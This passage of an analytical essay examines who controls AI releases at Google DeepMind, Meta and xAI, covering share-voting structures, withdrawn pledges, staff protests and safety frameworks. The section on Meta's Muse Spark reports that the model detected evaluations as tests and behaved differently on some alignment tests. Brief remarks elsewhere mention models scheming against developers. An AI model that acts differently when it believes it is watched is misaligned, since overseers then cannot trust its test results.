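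Google could answer much of this by saying publicly whether the team still has full access to models in development and whether it can escalate an objection above both Kavukcuoglu and Walker. With those rights, the team might well be better off than before, but without them it could end up explaining decisions other people had already made.

### A pledge withdrawn

Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018, after an employee revolt over Project Maven, a defence contract. The principles included a public commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025, Google removed that commitment and published a new version of the Frontier Safety Framework.

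Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced the change and argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. People can reasonably hold that view, and an absolute ban on weapons work is different from caution about AGI. But the episode is awkward for anyone who relied on Hassabis to keep such limits in place. Military use was one of the things DeepMind's founders wanted to rule out when they sold the company, and Hassabis, the person best placed to defend that condition, publicly endorsed dropping it. He may have been persuaded, or decided that he couldn't win. Google's published principles had no amendment rule requiring it to ask anyone else.

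### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Seven weeks later, on 25 March 2025, Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing a safety report. It published a short model card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available.

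At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to assess the risks of frontier models before deploying them and to be open about how they did so. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking that promise. Their open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, asked the company to define deployment and to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable.

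The parliamentarians had the stronger argument about the word "experimental". Someone who wants help with a weapon can use a model whatever its label, and a report published three weeks after launch comes too late to help anyone outside the company object beforehand. There is weaker evidence that Google skipped the tests, which would be more serious. Google said that it had kept its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, and it could have run the tests on time even though it published the report late.

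Version 3.1 of the framework partly settles the dispute about definitions. It treats any release to people outside Google as an external deployment and exempts only small private releases. It requires an assessment before release but doesn't require Google to publish it. Google says only that it "aims" to inform governments, and only when a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. SB 53 now requires more disclosure than the framework, because developers must publish a report no later than the launch of a new frontier model.

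### What the staff could and could not change

The hardest dispute of 2026 was over the Pentagon's use of Gemini. In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use it on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, then signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider.

Alex Turner, who had worked on the lab's safety team for more than two years, spent months arguing against such a deal inside the company. He tried and failed to recruit Dean as an ally, and resigned in June. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Several employees have said publicly that they quit over the agreement, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The LessWrong post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* calls the affair "a cautionary tale", because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on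 the condition that nothing like this would happen.

The letter was much weaker than the OpenAI staff's threat to resign in November 2023, because its signatories were well under 1% of Google's workforce and asked for a change of policy without threatening to leave. Researchers who do leave mostly go one at a time. In a single week in June, the lab lost John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project, to OpenAI. Nolan's sources attributed such exits to a mix of rivals' money, frustration at falling behind and the hope of shares in a company about to go public. Departures for these reasons give Google no incentive to be more cautious, and some give it an incentive to move faster.

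In May, a group in London tried a more durable approach by asking Google to recognise a union, the first such formal attempt at a frontier lab. Google declined voluntary recognition and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. If the union wins statutory recognition, British rules would entitle it to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. It would have no right to stop a contract or a model, though organised staff could more easily make a credible threat.

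### A rich parent and a respected scientist

Google DeepMind is arguably safer inside Alphabet than it would be alone. Alphabet planned to invest as much as $205 billion in 2026, much of it for AI, and doesn't need to please new investors every year. Page and Brin's votes protect it from a fund that wants faster launches. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without it because it also has chips, a cloud business and other products.

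Events in 2026 partly support this. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates, yet the Gemini app still had more than 950 million monthly users. Engineers blamed the delays largely on the company's neglect of coding, so the delays are not evidence of a safety veto. But they show that Google can survive releasing a flagship model months late, and a delay for safety would have hurt it about as much.

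Google responded to being late by trying to speed up. One engineer described 60-hour weeks and a constant feeling of having to catch up. Pichai told the lab "We have to accelerate all this work" in the same note in which he replaced the lab's chief executive with someone who reports directly to him. A rich parent company can afford to wait, but that protects the public only if its leaders want to use the money that way.

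Hassabis mattered here because, of everyone in Alphabet's chain of command, he probably comes closest to meeting Yudkowsky's demand for commanders who understand the danger. He has spent his career on AGI, and in 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. As chair he still advises on models and research, and Pichai would surely think hard before ignoring a public warning from him.

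Even so, nothing in the public record shows that Hassabis has the power to stop a release. It is also unclear whether the staff would revolt on his behalf, as OpenAI's did for Altman. Nolan's sources called him "known but not seen", though Google insists that he is often in the London office. In a dispute with Pichai, he could rely on his reputation, the threat of resignation and perhaps a 2014 contract that no outsider has read. His influence may be considerable, but it depends on Pichai, Page and Brin continuing to value his judgment.

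Dean apparently saw a related limit. He left in August to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that will automate research, with Alphabet as an investor. He said that being outside a public company gave his team room for choices that are not purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The remark is partly a sales pitch, because Dean was raising his new company's profile, but it is still striking coming from Google's former chief scientist.

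The stronger case is that the protection is personal and revocable. Google refused DeepMind independence in 2021, dropped a public pledge in 2025 and took the lab's chief executive out of daily command in 2026, all without needing the consent of anyone outside the company. All three decisions may have been defensible, and none involved releasing a dangerous model. But a safeguard that depends on a few people's goodwill is hard to rely on for the year Yudkowsky worries about, when those people would be under the most pressure.

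In July 2026 Hassabis called for a standards body within the US government to oversee frontier labs, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body could overrule Google from outside the company, which his ethics board never visibly did. Page and Brin could act without waiting for Congress. They could use their voting majority to elect directors committed to giving an independent committee a binding veto over Gemini releases, and they could publish the committee's rules.

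## Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta's AI

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Meta as Facebook in 2004, can outvote all of its other shareholders combined, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to supervise him. He is also the chief executive and chairs the board. Nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has that combination of powers. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for example, have to vote together to overrule the other shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

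### How 13% of the shares becomes 61% of the votes

Meta's *Schedule 14A Information* (2026), the proxy statement for its May meeting, lists Zuckerberg's holdings on 1 April. He had 341.8 million Class B shares with ten votes each, and control of about 640,000 ordinary Class A shares that belong to a charity. That was about 13.5% of the company and 60.8% of the votes. The formula for founders' votes, with *f* = 0.1347 and *k* = 10, gives almost the same answer:

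1.347 / (1.347 + 0.865) = 60.9%.

The small difference comes from about 550,000 ten-vote shares that other people hold.

Like Page and Brin, Zuckerberg loses votes when he sells Class B shares. But he could sell about 110 million, nearly a third of his holding, and still have a majority of the votes, while they would lose their majority after selling less than a tenth of theirs. His share of the votes rose from 53.7% in 2013 to about 60.6% in October 2026, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). It rose because Meta bought back more Class A shares than it gave to employees.

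### The October 2026 share plan

Meta hasn't bought back any shares for four quarters because it wants the cash for AI. It spent $34.9 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion, from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

On 26 October Meta launched a sale of about $35 billion in stock. According to Meta, $22.5 billion of this was Class A stock, and the rest was preferred stock that later converts into common shares. Meta also outlined a programme to sell up to $60 billion of new, non-voting Class C stock. EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026) reports that this programme would not begin before early 2027.

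None of this threatens Zuckerberg's majority. Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion in equity before he lost it. On the April figures, Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new one-vote shares for him to lose it, so Gerut's figure implies a price of roughly $575 a share. If the whole $35 billion became voting stock at that price, his share of the votes would fall from 60.6% to about 60%. If Meta raised all $95 billion in voting stock, it would fall to about 59%.

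Class C would help Zuckerberg more if Meta kept issuing stock for many years, but he did not need it to keep control through this round of fundraising. It also lets him take money out. Under the plan, every shareholder receives one Class C share for each share they own. Zuckerberg can sell 20% of his new shares at once, which would cut his economic stake by about a tenth without reducing his votes. He can sell the rest only if he gives up an equal number of voting shares. Gerut says Zuckerberg wanted to keep control while funding his philanthropy and preparing for a proposed California wealth tax that could cost him billions.

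The board gave the negotiations to a committee of three independent directors: Tony Xu of DoorDash, the former ambassador Robert Kimmitt and the technology investor Charles Songhurst. The talks grew heated, and the committee discussed resigning. That conflict is better evidence of independence than a unanimous vote would be, and the directors may have won the limit on selling the other 80%. But Zuckerberg could replace the directors he was bargaining with, and Xu had disclosed that he was a friend of Zuckerberg's.

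The shareholders gave their approval in one day, without a meeting. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), seven of Zuckerberg's holding companies, which together had 56.1% of the votes, signed a written consent on 20 October. Other shareholders received a notice that they did not need to do anything.

Some Meta shareholders sued to block Zuckerberg's plan to issue non-voting shares. Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* says the plaintiffs include union pension funds, and *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) quotes their complaint that he "has always been fixated with his control". Meta answers that independent directors recommended the plan. *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power* (Scott, 2026) reports that the company has agreed not to issue the shares, known as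 Class C, during the case, which is due to go to trial in April 2027. A Delaware judge can therefore delay Zuckerberg, at least on a question of shareholders' money. Nobody could bring a similar suit merely because Meta had released a model dangerous to the public.

### What the other shareholders want

Zuckerberg can elect every director and defeat any shareholder proposal. The vote counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) allow an estimate of how the other shareholders voted in May, assuming he voted all his shares as the board recommended.

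| Proposal | Support overall | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executives' pay every year | 27.1% | 87% |
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85% |
| Report on the oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Assess how AI chatbots affect data protection | 6.6% | 21% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11% |

NorthStar Asset Management (2026) urged shareholders to support one vote per share, arguing that the present structure had "insulated management from accountability". About 85% of the other votes supported its proposal, which still lost by almost three to one. Director John Elkann kept his seat even though about 55% of the other votes were against him.

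The AI proposals would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes, since two thirds of the other votes opposed the most popular one. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), from a firm that advises investors on how to vote, found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. It suggests that investors are reluctant to override a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Those proposals were about data, energy and similar matters, so the results are weak evidence of how investors would vote on a dangerous model. Still, giving every share one vote would mainly transfer power to people who have shown little interest in supervising AI. They also don't want to remove Zuckerberg, since roughly 79% of the other votes supported him as a director.

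The board might be a better check if it set its own agenda. SHARE, a Canadian shareholder group, complained in 2024 that a board without that power discusses only what the chief executive and chair chooses. Meta has since created a risk and strategy committee, which Songhurst chairs. One of its members, the investor Marc Andreessen, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". A director with that view is unlikely to press Zuckerberg to delay a model.

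### Who runs the AI work

In June 2025 Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He was unhappy with Llama 4, the models Meta had released that April. He recruited researchers from rivals by offering them very high pay, and Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became the division's chief scientist.

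Wang had shown some concern about the dangers of AI. Three months before he joined Meta, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It treats the loss of control over advanced AI as a serious threat, and compares the situation to that of nuclear weapons. But the paper doesn't show what Wang would do if Zuckerberg wanted to release a model that Wang thought unsafe. Wang has no significant voting power, and Zuckerberg can fire him. He could refuse or resign, and a resignation would be embarrassing because Zuckerberg paid so much to hire him, but it wouldn't stop the release.

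Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's research lab in 2013 and shared computing's Turing Award, reported to Wang after the reorganisation. He left at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI models of the physical world. LeCun thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he had long dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. When he left, Meta lost a famous scientist who argued for open research and was willing to contradict his employer in public, but he was unlikely to have held a model back because of alignment.

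### How a model gets released

Meta published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. Staff start from a catastrophe, such as an attack with a new biological weapon, and work out the steps someone would need to take to cause it. They then test how far a model would help with those steps and give the model one of three ratings.

- **Moderate:** Meta can release the model with suitable safeguards.
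- **High:** The model would help significantly but would not be enough to make the attack possible. Meta keeps it inside the company until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** The model would "uniquely enable" the attack, and Meta cannot reduce that risk enough. Development stops.

The word "uniquely" makes the critical rating hard to reach, because Meta's model does not uniquely enable an attack that a rival's model or an existing tool already makes possible. As with Google's similar rule, a competitor's careless release can make it easier for Meta to justify its own next release.

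Under the 2025 framework, a leadership team reviews the results and can ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the release. The framework does not name the team's members, but their identity matters less at Meta than it would elsewhere because Zuckerberg can overrule or dismiss any of them. OpenAI's foundation committee can halt a release that Altman wants, but nobody at Meta has that power over Zuckerberg.

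In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The main change was that staff must now also assess the risk of humans losing control of a model. The 2025 version covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model could have passed every test in it while scheming against its developers.

Meta applied the new framework to Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta then found early signs that this awareness affected the model's behaviour on a few alignment tests, though not on tests of dangerous abilities. Meta decided the finding was no reason to block the release.

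That may well have been the right decision, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe can be released even if its motives are unclear. But good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model detects that it is being tested, and this will matter more for stronger models. Meta deserves credit for disclosing the result. As at Google, SB 53 makes the framework binding but lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

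### From open to closed models

In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that Meta should let anyone download its models because this would spread power more widely, make the models safer through outside scrutiny and free Meta from dependence on its competitors. Meta's Llama models were then the best-known American models that anyone could download and modify.

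A year later, in an essay on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026, 21 months after presenting openness as a principle, Meta released its best model, Muse Spark, as a closed model. It said it hoped to open later versions.

Zuckerberg had allowed for this in an April 2024 interview, when he said that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed in a way that made it irresponsible. Commercial motives also fit the timing. Llama 4 had disappointed developers, Chinese companies were building on open models, and Meta was spending too much on AI to give the results away.

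Closing the best model probably makes Meta safer by Yudkowsky's standard. Once people have downloaded a model, Meta cannot withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards, whereas it can shut down a closed model that runs on its own servers. In this case, Zuckerberg's control allowed a quick change for the better. But he did not need approval under a charter or from a trust or outside body, and he would not need it to reverse the change. If he decided next year that an open release would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Meta, the main obstacle would be the safety framework, which his own employees would apply.

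### The chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, and gave examples of acceptable replies. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had approved the document.

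Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about the safety of children. The Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots. Meta retrained its chatbots to avoid romantic talk with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

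It is less clear how much Zuckerberg knew. Reuters did not report that he had approved the rules, but it cited two people who said he had scolded managers for being too cautious with digital companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit in January 2026 also suggest that he rejected parental controls that staff had pushed for. According to another document in the case, he wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively.

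These rules concerned a different kind of harm from the catastrophes in Meta's safety framework, and Meta may take more care over biological weapons. The episode is still relevant because lawyers, engineers and an ethicist approved something that almost any outsider would have rejected immediately. If Zuckerberg had made it known that he wanted fewer restrictions, the reviewers had reason to be lenient even if he never saw the document. Meta changed course only when journalists, senators and attorneys general became involved, and Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta gave him no authority over them.

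### What a secure founder can do

Founder control has a real advantage for safety because Zuckerberg can disappoint investors without being replaced. If he cancelled a dangerous AI model, no fund could remove him for it. Meta could also survive for a while without a leading model, since it earned $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from advertising. Investors may even benefit from founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed slightly. That comparison cannot show that founder control caused the difference, since the most promising companies can most easily insist on it.

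But nothing obliges Zuckerberg to use this freedom for safety. Meta is not a public benefit corporation, and no body like Anthropic's trust chooses its directors. So far he has used his freedom mostly to go faster. In September 2025 he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence was the bigger risk. Few chief executives who could be fired would say that so calmly. The same willingness to lose money would help a chief executive who wanted to stop development, but Meta is not publicly known to have delayed a major model over a catastrophic risk when he wanted to release it.

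Zuckerberg could limit his own control over Meta's AI. The written consent of October 2026 shows how easily he can change Meta's charter once the board agrees. A similar change could give an independent body a single share with the power to block AI releases. For that limit to hold if he changed his mind, he would have to give up the power to cancel it on his own.

### What Zuckerberg thinks of the danger

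Zuckerberg has shown little sign of sharing MIRI's fears. In 2017 he called people who talked up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". In his 2024 essay he mentioned the worry that an AI system might copy itself or pursue a goal at humanity's expense, but argued that open models should be safer in this respect because more people can examine them. By July 2025 he had become more cautious, accepting that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be rigorous about them. But he has said little in public about how anyone would align such a system, or what evidence would persuade him to stop building it.

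His ambition is also close to the wish for "an AGI in every household" that Yudkowsky called disqualifying. Zuckerberg said in April 2026 that Meta was on track to deliver "personal superintelligence to billions of people", according to Meta (2026). A superintelligence that runs on Meta's servers, with limits that Meta can tighten, is, however, less dangerous than code that every household can alter. But that difference depends on Meta keeping its strongest models closed, and Zuckerberg can reverse that policy at any time.

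## Elon Musk's command of xAI

Elon Musk has about 82% of the votes at SpaceX, which has owned xAI and its Grok models since February 2026, compared with Mark Zuckerberg's share of about 61% at Meta. Unlike Zuckerberg, Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could wipe out humanity. He helped found OpenAI partly because he feared that one man, Demis Hassabis, might end up controlling AGI.

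### The struggle for control of OpenAI

By 2016 Musk was worried about an "AI dictatorship" under Google DeepMind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. OpenAI's founders had at first planned a strong check on their own lab. In November 2015 Sam Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk would have held one of the board's five seats.

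OpenAI (2024) published Altman's proposal along with other emails while Musk was suing the company. OpenAI chose which emails to release and added hostile headings, but Musk's own words are still good evidence of what he wanted.

In summer 2017 Musk and the other founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power. Musk wanted to be its chief executive, and his associate Shivon Zilis reported that he was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of it. In September he wrote to Ilya Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

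Under his plan, Musk would appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Altman and Greg Brockman would hold three more seats. The board would then grow to perhaps 16, reducing his share of the seats from four sevenths to a quarter, which he called his minimum comfort level. He wrote that if everyone else on such a board opposed the founders, "we should probably lose".

Musk could have kept control for as long as he wanted, even though he seemed prepared to be outvoted. His appointees would have held four of the seven board seats, and each new director would have needed approval from all but one of the existing directors. Any two of his appointees could therefore have blocked new directors and preserved his majority.

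Sutskever and Brockman raised a similar worry on 20 September, telling Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and that he might keep it whatever he intended now. Musk had apparently argued that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once OpenAI was on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces this passage, and the Associated Press quotes the same email in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

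Musk answered within minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. OpenAI says Reid Hoffman covered salaries in the meantime. Musk then proposed merging the lab into Tesla, his car company. The others refused, and he left in February 2018.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* adds that Musk said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it, and that he talked about his children controlling AGI. This is an opponent's recollection, so it deserves less weight than the emails.

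Sutskever and Brockman were able to stop Musk from taking control of OpenAI because they objected before he had it and because someone else could pay the staff. At xAI, Musk had control from the start.

### From benefit corporation to SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. Its legal form has changed four times since.

| Date | Step | Effect on outside checks |
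|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Musk founds xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation | Adds a duty to benefit society, a yearly outside assessment and a public report |
| May 2024 | xAI gives up benefit status | Removes all three |
| March 2025 | xAI buys X, Musk's social network | Adds no independent owner, since Musk controls both companies |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | Puts xAI under SpaceX's board, which Musk also controls |
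| June 2026 | SpaceX lists its shares | Adds public disclosure and an independent audit committee, but limits shareholders' lawsuits |

The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains xAI's original duties as a benefit corporation, which seem to have restrained nobody in practice. According to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's reporting, xAI never published an impact report, and Musk's lawyer was still describing it in court as a public benefit corporation in May 2025, a year after it had stopped being one. The timing of the change was awkward for Musk because he was in a legal fight with OpenAI when xAI dropped the status, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* notes.

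SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both mergers as deals between companies "under common control", so Musk was in effect on both sides. According to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, Musk now calls the AI unit SpaceXAI and plans to rename it SpaceXSI, after President Trump ordered that AI be called "super intelligence".

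The stock market listing was the only step since 2023 that added much of a check on Musk. SpaceX must now disclose its losses, large contracts and conflicts of interest to investors, much of which was private before. But investors can do little about what they learn.

### A chief executive whom only Musk can dismiss

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of the prospectus, lists Musk's holdings as 849 million Class A shares with one vote each and 5.2 billion Class B shares with ten. He would own about 46% of the shares after the listing, but SpaceX calculated that he would have 82.4% of the votes, or 82.3% if its banks used their full option to buy extra shares. His holdings include 1.3 billion restricted shares that he has not yet earned but can already vote, which carry about a fifth of all votes.

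Founders often hold extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. SpaceX's rule for removing Musk is more unusual, because only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he owns 91.6% of Class B. Lucian Bebchuk, who co-wrote the study of controllers with small stakes, called the rule "not common" in Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because boards usually keep the power to dismiss a chief executive. Overseers of investment funds complained in a letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose his job only if he votes against himself.

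OpenAI's directors could at least dismiss Altman for a few days. SpaceX's directors could not legally do even that.

Class B holders also elect 51% of the board, rounded up, and Musk's overall majority lets him choose the rest, so no director can keep a seat for long without his support. As a controlled company, SpaceX doesn't need a majority of independent directors, and it warns that some directors may also work for Musk's other businesses. Donald Harrison, a director for more than a decade, resigned in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections* (2026).

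Musk would find it hard to lose control by accident. He could sell about 3.8 billion Class B shares, nearly three quarters of his holding, before his share of the votes fell to 50%. Zuckerberg could sell nearly a third of his before reaching that point. Even below 50%, Musk would choose most of the board as long as he held more Class B stock than everyone else combined. The other holders have about 477 million Class B shares between them, far fewer than his restricted shares alone.

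Class B shares usually lose their extra votes when they change hands, but SpaceX makes exceptions for some transfers within a family. These exceptions could let Musk's children inherit control of Grok without anyone having to check whether they understand alignment. According to OpenAI's account of the 2017 talks, Musk was already thinking about handing AGI to his children then.

### Limits on shareholder lawsuits

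SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024 and has made full use of Texas law to protect its directors. A shareholder who wants to sue them on the company's behalf needs 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. The plaintiff must then prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

SpaceX's bylaws also prohibit class actions and jury trials, and send most disputes to a Texas business court, with arbitration as a fallback. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) describes this as one of the most comprehensive systems of its kind at any large newly listed company. A suit like the one pension funds brought against Meta over its non-voting shares would probably be much harder to bring against SpaceX.

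The rule on shareholder proposals is even stricter. A shareholder who wants a vote on, for example, a safety committee for Grok must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so nobody can meet the second condition without asking him.

SpaceX admits that courts haven't tested the rule on proposals, though a federal court upheld a similar 3% threshold for lawsuits at another Texas company. Few shareholders would sue over a dangerous model anyway. The greater loss may be the information that lawsuits can uncover, such as what Musk's lawsuit revealed about OpenAI's safety committee.

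### Money, computing sites and direct orders

xAI depends on SpaceX's money. The AI business, which includes X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and spent another $12.7 billion on capital projects. SpaceX's satellite internet business, mainly Starlink, earned $4.4 billion in operating income that year. In the second quarter of 2026 the AI unit lost $1.26 billion, and Starlink was still SpaceX's only profitable segment, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Researchers who disagreed with Musk could resign, but to continue their work on the same scale they would need an outside backer with a great deal of money and computing power, as OpenAI's staff had in Microsoft.

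SpaceX trains Grok at its Colossus data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Under agreements from May 2026, it also rents about 325,000 chips there to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. After the first three months, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX tells investors that it can take the capacity back for its own projects if necessary.

Musk has some practical control over Anthropic, a rival lab, because he could withdraw a large amount of its computing power within about three months. He could do this because he thought the company reckless or because he wanted the chips for Grok. He would have to give up a lot of money, since a single customer, apparently Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter.

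Musk also deals with the engineers directly. In November 2026 he reportedly renamed their group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" and criticised their progress (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026). Engineers criticised in this way would be unlikely to ask him for another month of safety tests.

At least half of xAI's twelve founders had left by the middle of February 2026. One of them, Igor Babuschkin, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that supports AI safety research. These exits alone don't show that the founders disagreed with Musk about safety.

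Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025 and now runs an AI safety think tank, makes a more direct complaint. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns, as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. Сизов (2026), in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, writes that Kim had repeatedly complained that xAI did not prioritize safety, and had worried that Grok could encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Kim says the company's leaders targeted him for trying to put guardrails on Grok, according to Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). These are one side's allegations. If they are true, his firing would discourage others at xAI from telling Musk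 to slow down.

When xAI introduced its team in July 2023, it named Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as an adviser, but an adviser cannot stop a release. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is responsible for Grok's safety now. Whoever it is ultimately answers to Musk, who is SpaceX's chief executive, chairman and chief technical officer. SpaceX warns investors that he does not work there full time, and he also runs Tesla. A safety lead with an urgent objection might struggle even to get his attention.

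### The case for a truth-seeking AI

Musk thinks the safest AI is one that tries to find the truth. SpaceX defines truth-seeking as the "relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", based on evidence and logic. Musk has given two main reasons for thinking this would make AI safe. First, he says that developers who train a model to give politically acceptable answers are teaching it to lie, which could be deadly in a very capable system. Second, he argued in 2023 that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would keep humans around, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

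The argument about lying is strong, because if a model reliably told the truth about its own plans, its developers could find out about a dangerous goal by asking. Much of the worry about misaligned AI concerns systems that hide what they are doing. But nobody yet knows how to train a model to be that honest, and calling a model truth-seeking doesn't solve the problem.

The argument about curiosity is much weaker, since biologists find mice interesting and still dissect them. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in 2023 that an AI could be curious about people without treating them well, and that developers did not know how to give a model a motive that precise. Musk's view also conflicts with one of Yudkowsky's basic premises, that human values are complicated and easy to get wrong. An AI that cared only about knowledge would lack most of them. Musk is far more worried about AI than Larry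 Page seemed to be, but he too expects a capable system to be friendly for a fairly simple reason.

When xAI trains Grok, someone also has to decide which of its answers are true. Musk has the final say, so training meant to make Grok truthful could easily teach it to give answers he approves of instead. Grok's public failures suggest that this risk is real.

Musk's reasons for building such a system himself have also drawn criticism. In July 2023 he said that he would pause advanced AI development if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic, so he would rather take part. Anthropic makes much the same argument. In August 2026 he gave a new reason why his company had to build powerful AI before others. Landymore (2026) called this reason "completely incomprehensible" in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*.

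### How Musk measures up to MIRI's demand

Musk seems to believe his warnings about AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, though by OpenAI's account he started xAI that same month. His support in 2024 for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, is better evidence, because the bill would have bound his own company. He could also act on his fears more easily than any other lab's leader, because no director or investor could dismiss him for cancelling the next Grok if he thought it too dangerous.

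That answers only part of Yudkowsky's demand, which applies to everyone in command. Musk's 2017 plan for OpenAI was similar, in that it called for every director to have a deep understanding of technology, some knowledge of AI and "strong & sensible morals". At SpaceX, such directors could advise Musk to stop but could not remove him if he refused. Yudkowsky's "adequate" level would allow the engineers to erase Grok against Musk's wishes, but he could then dismiss them and train it again.

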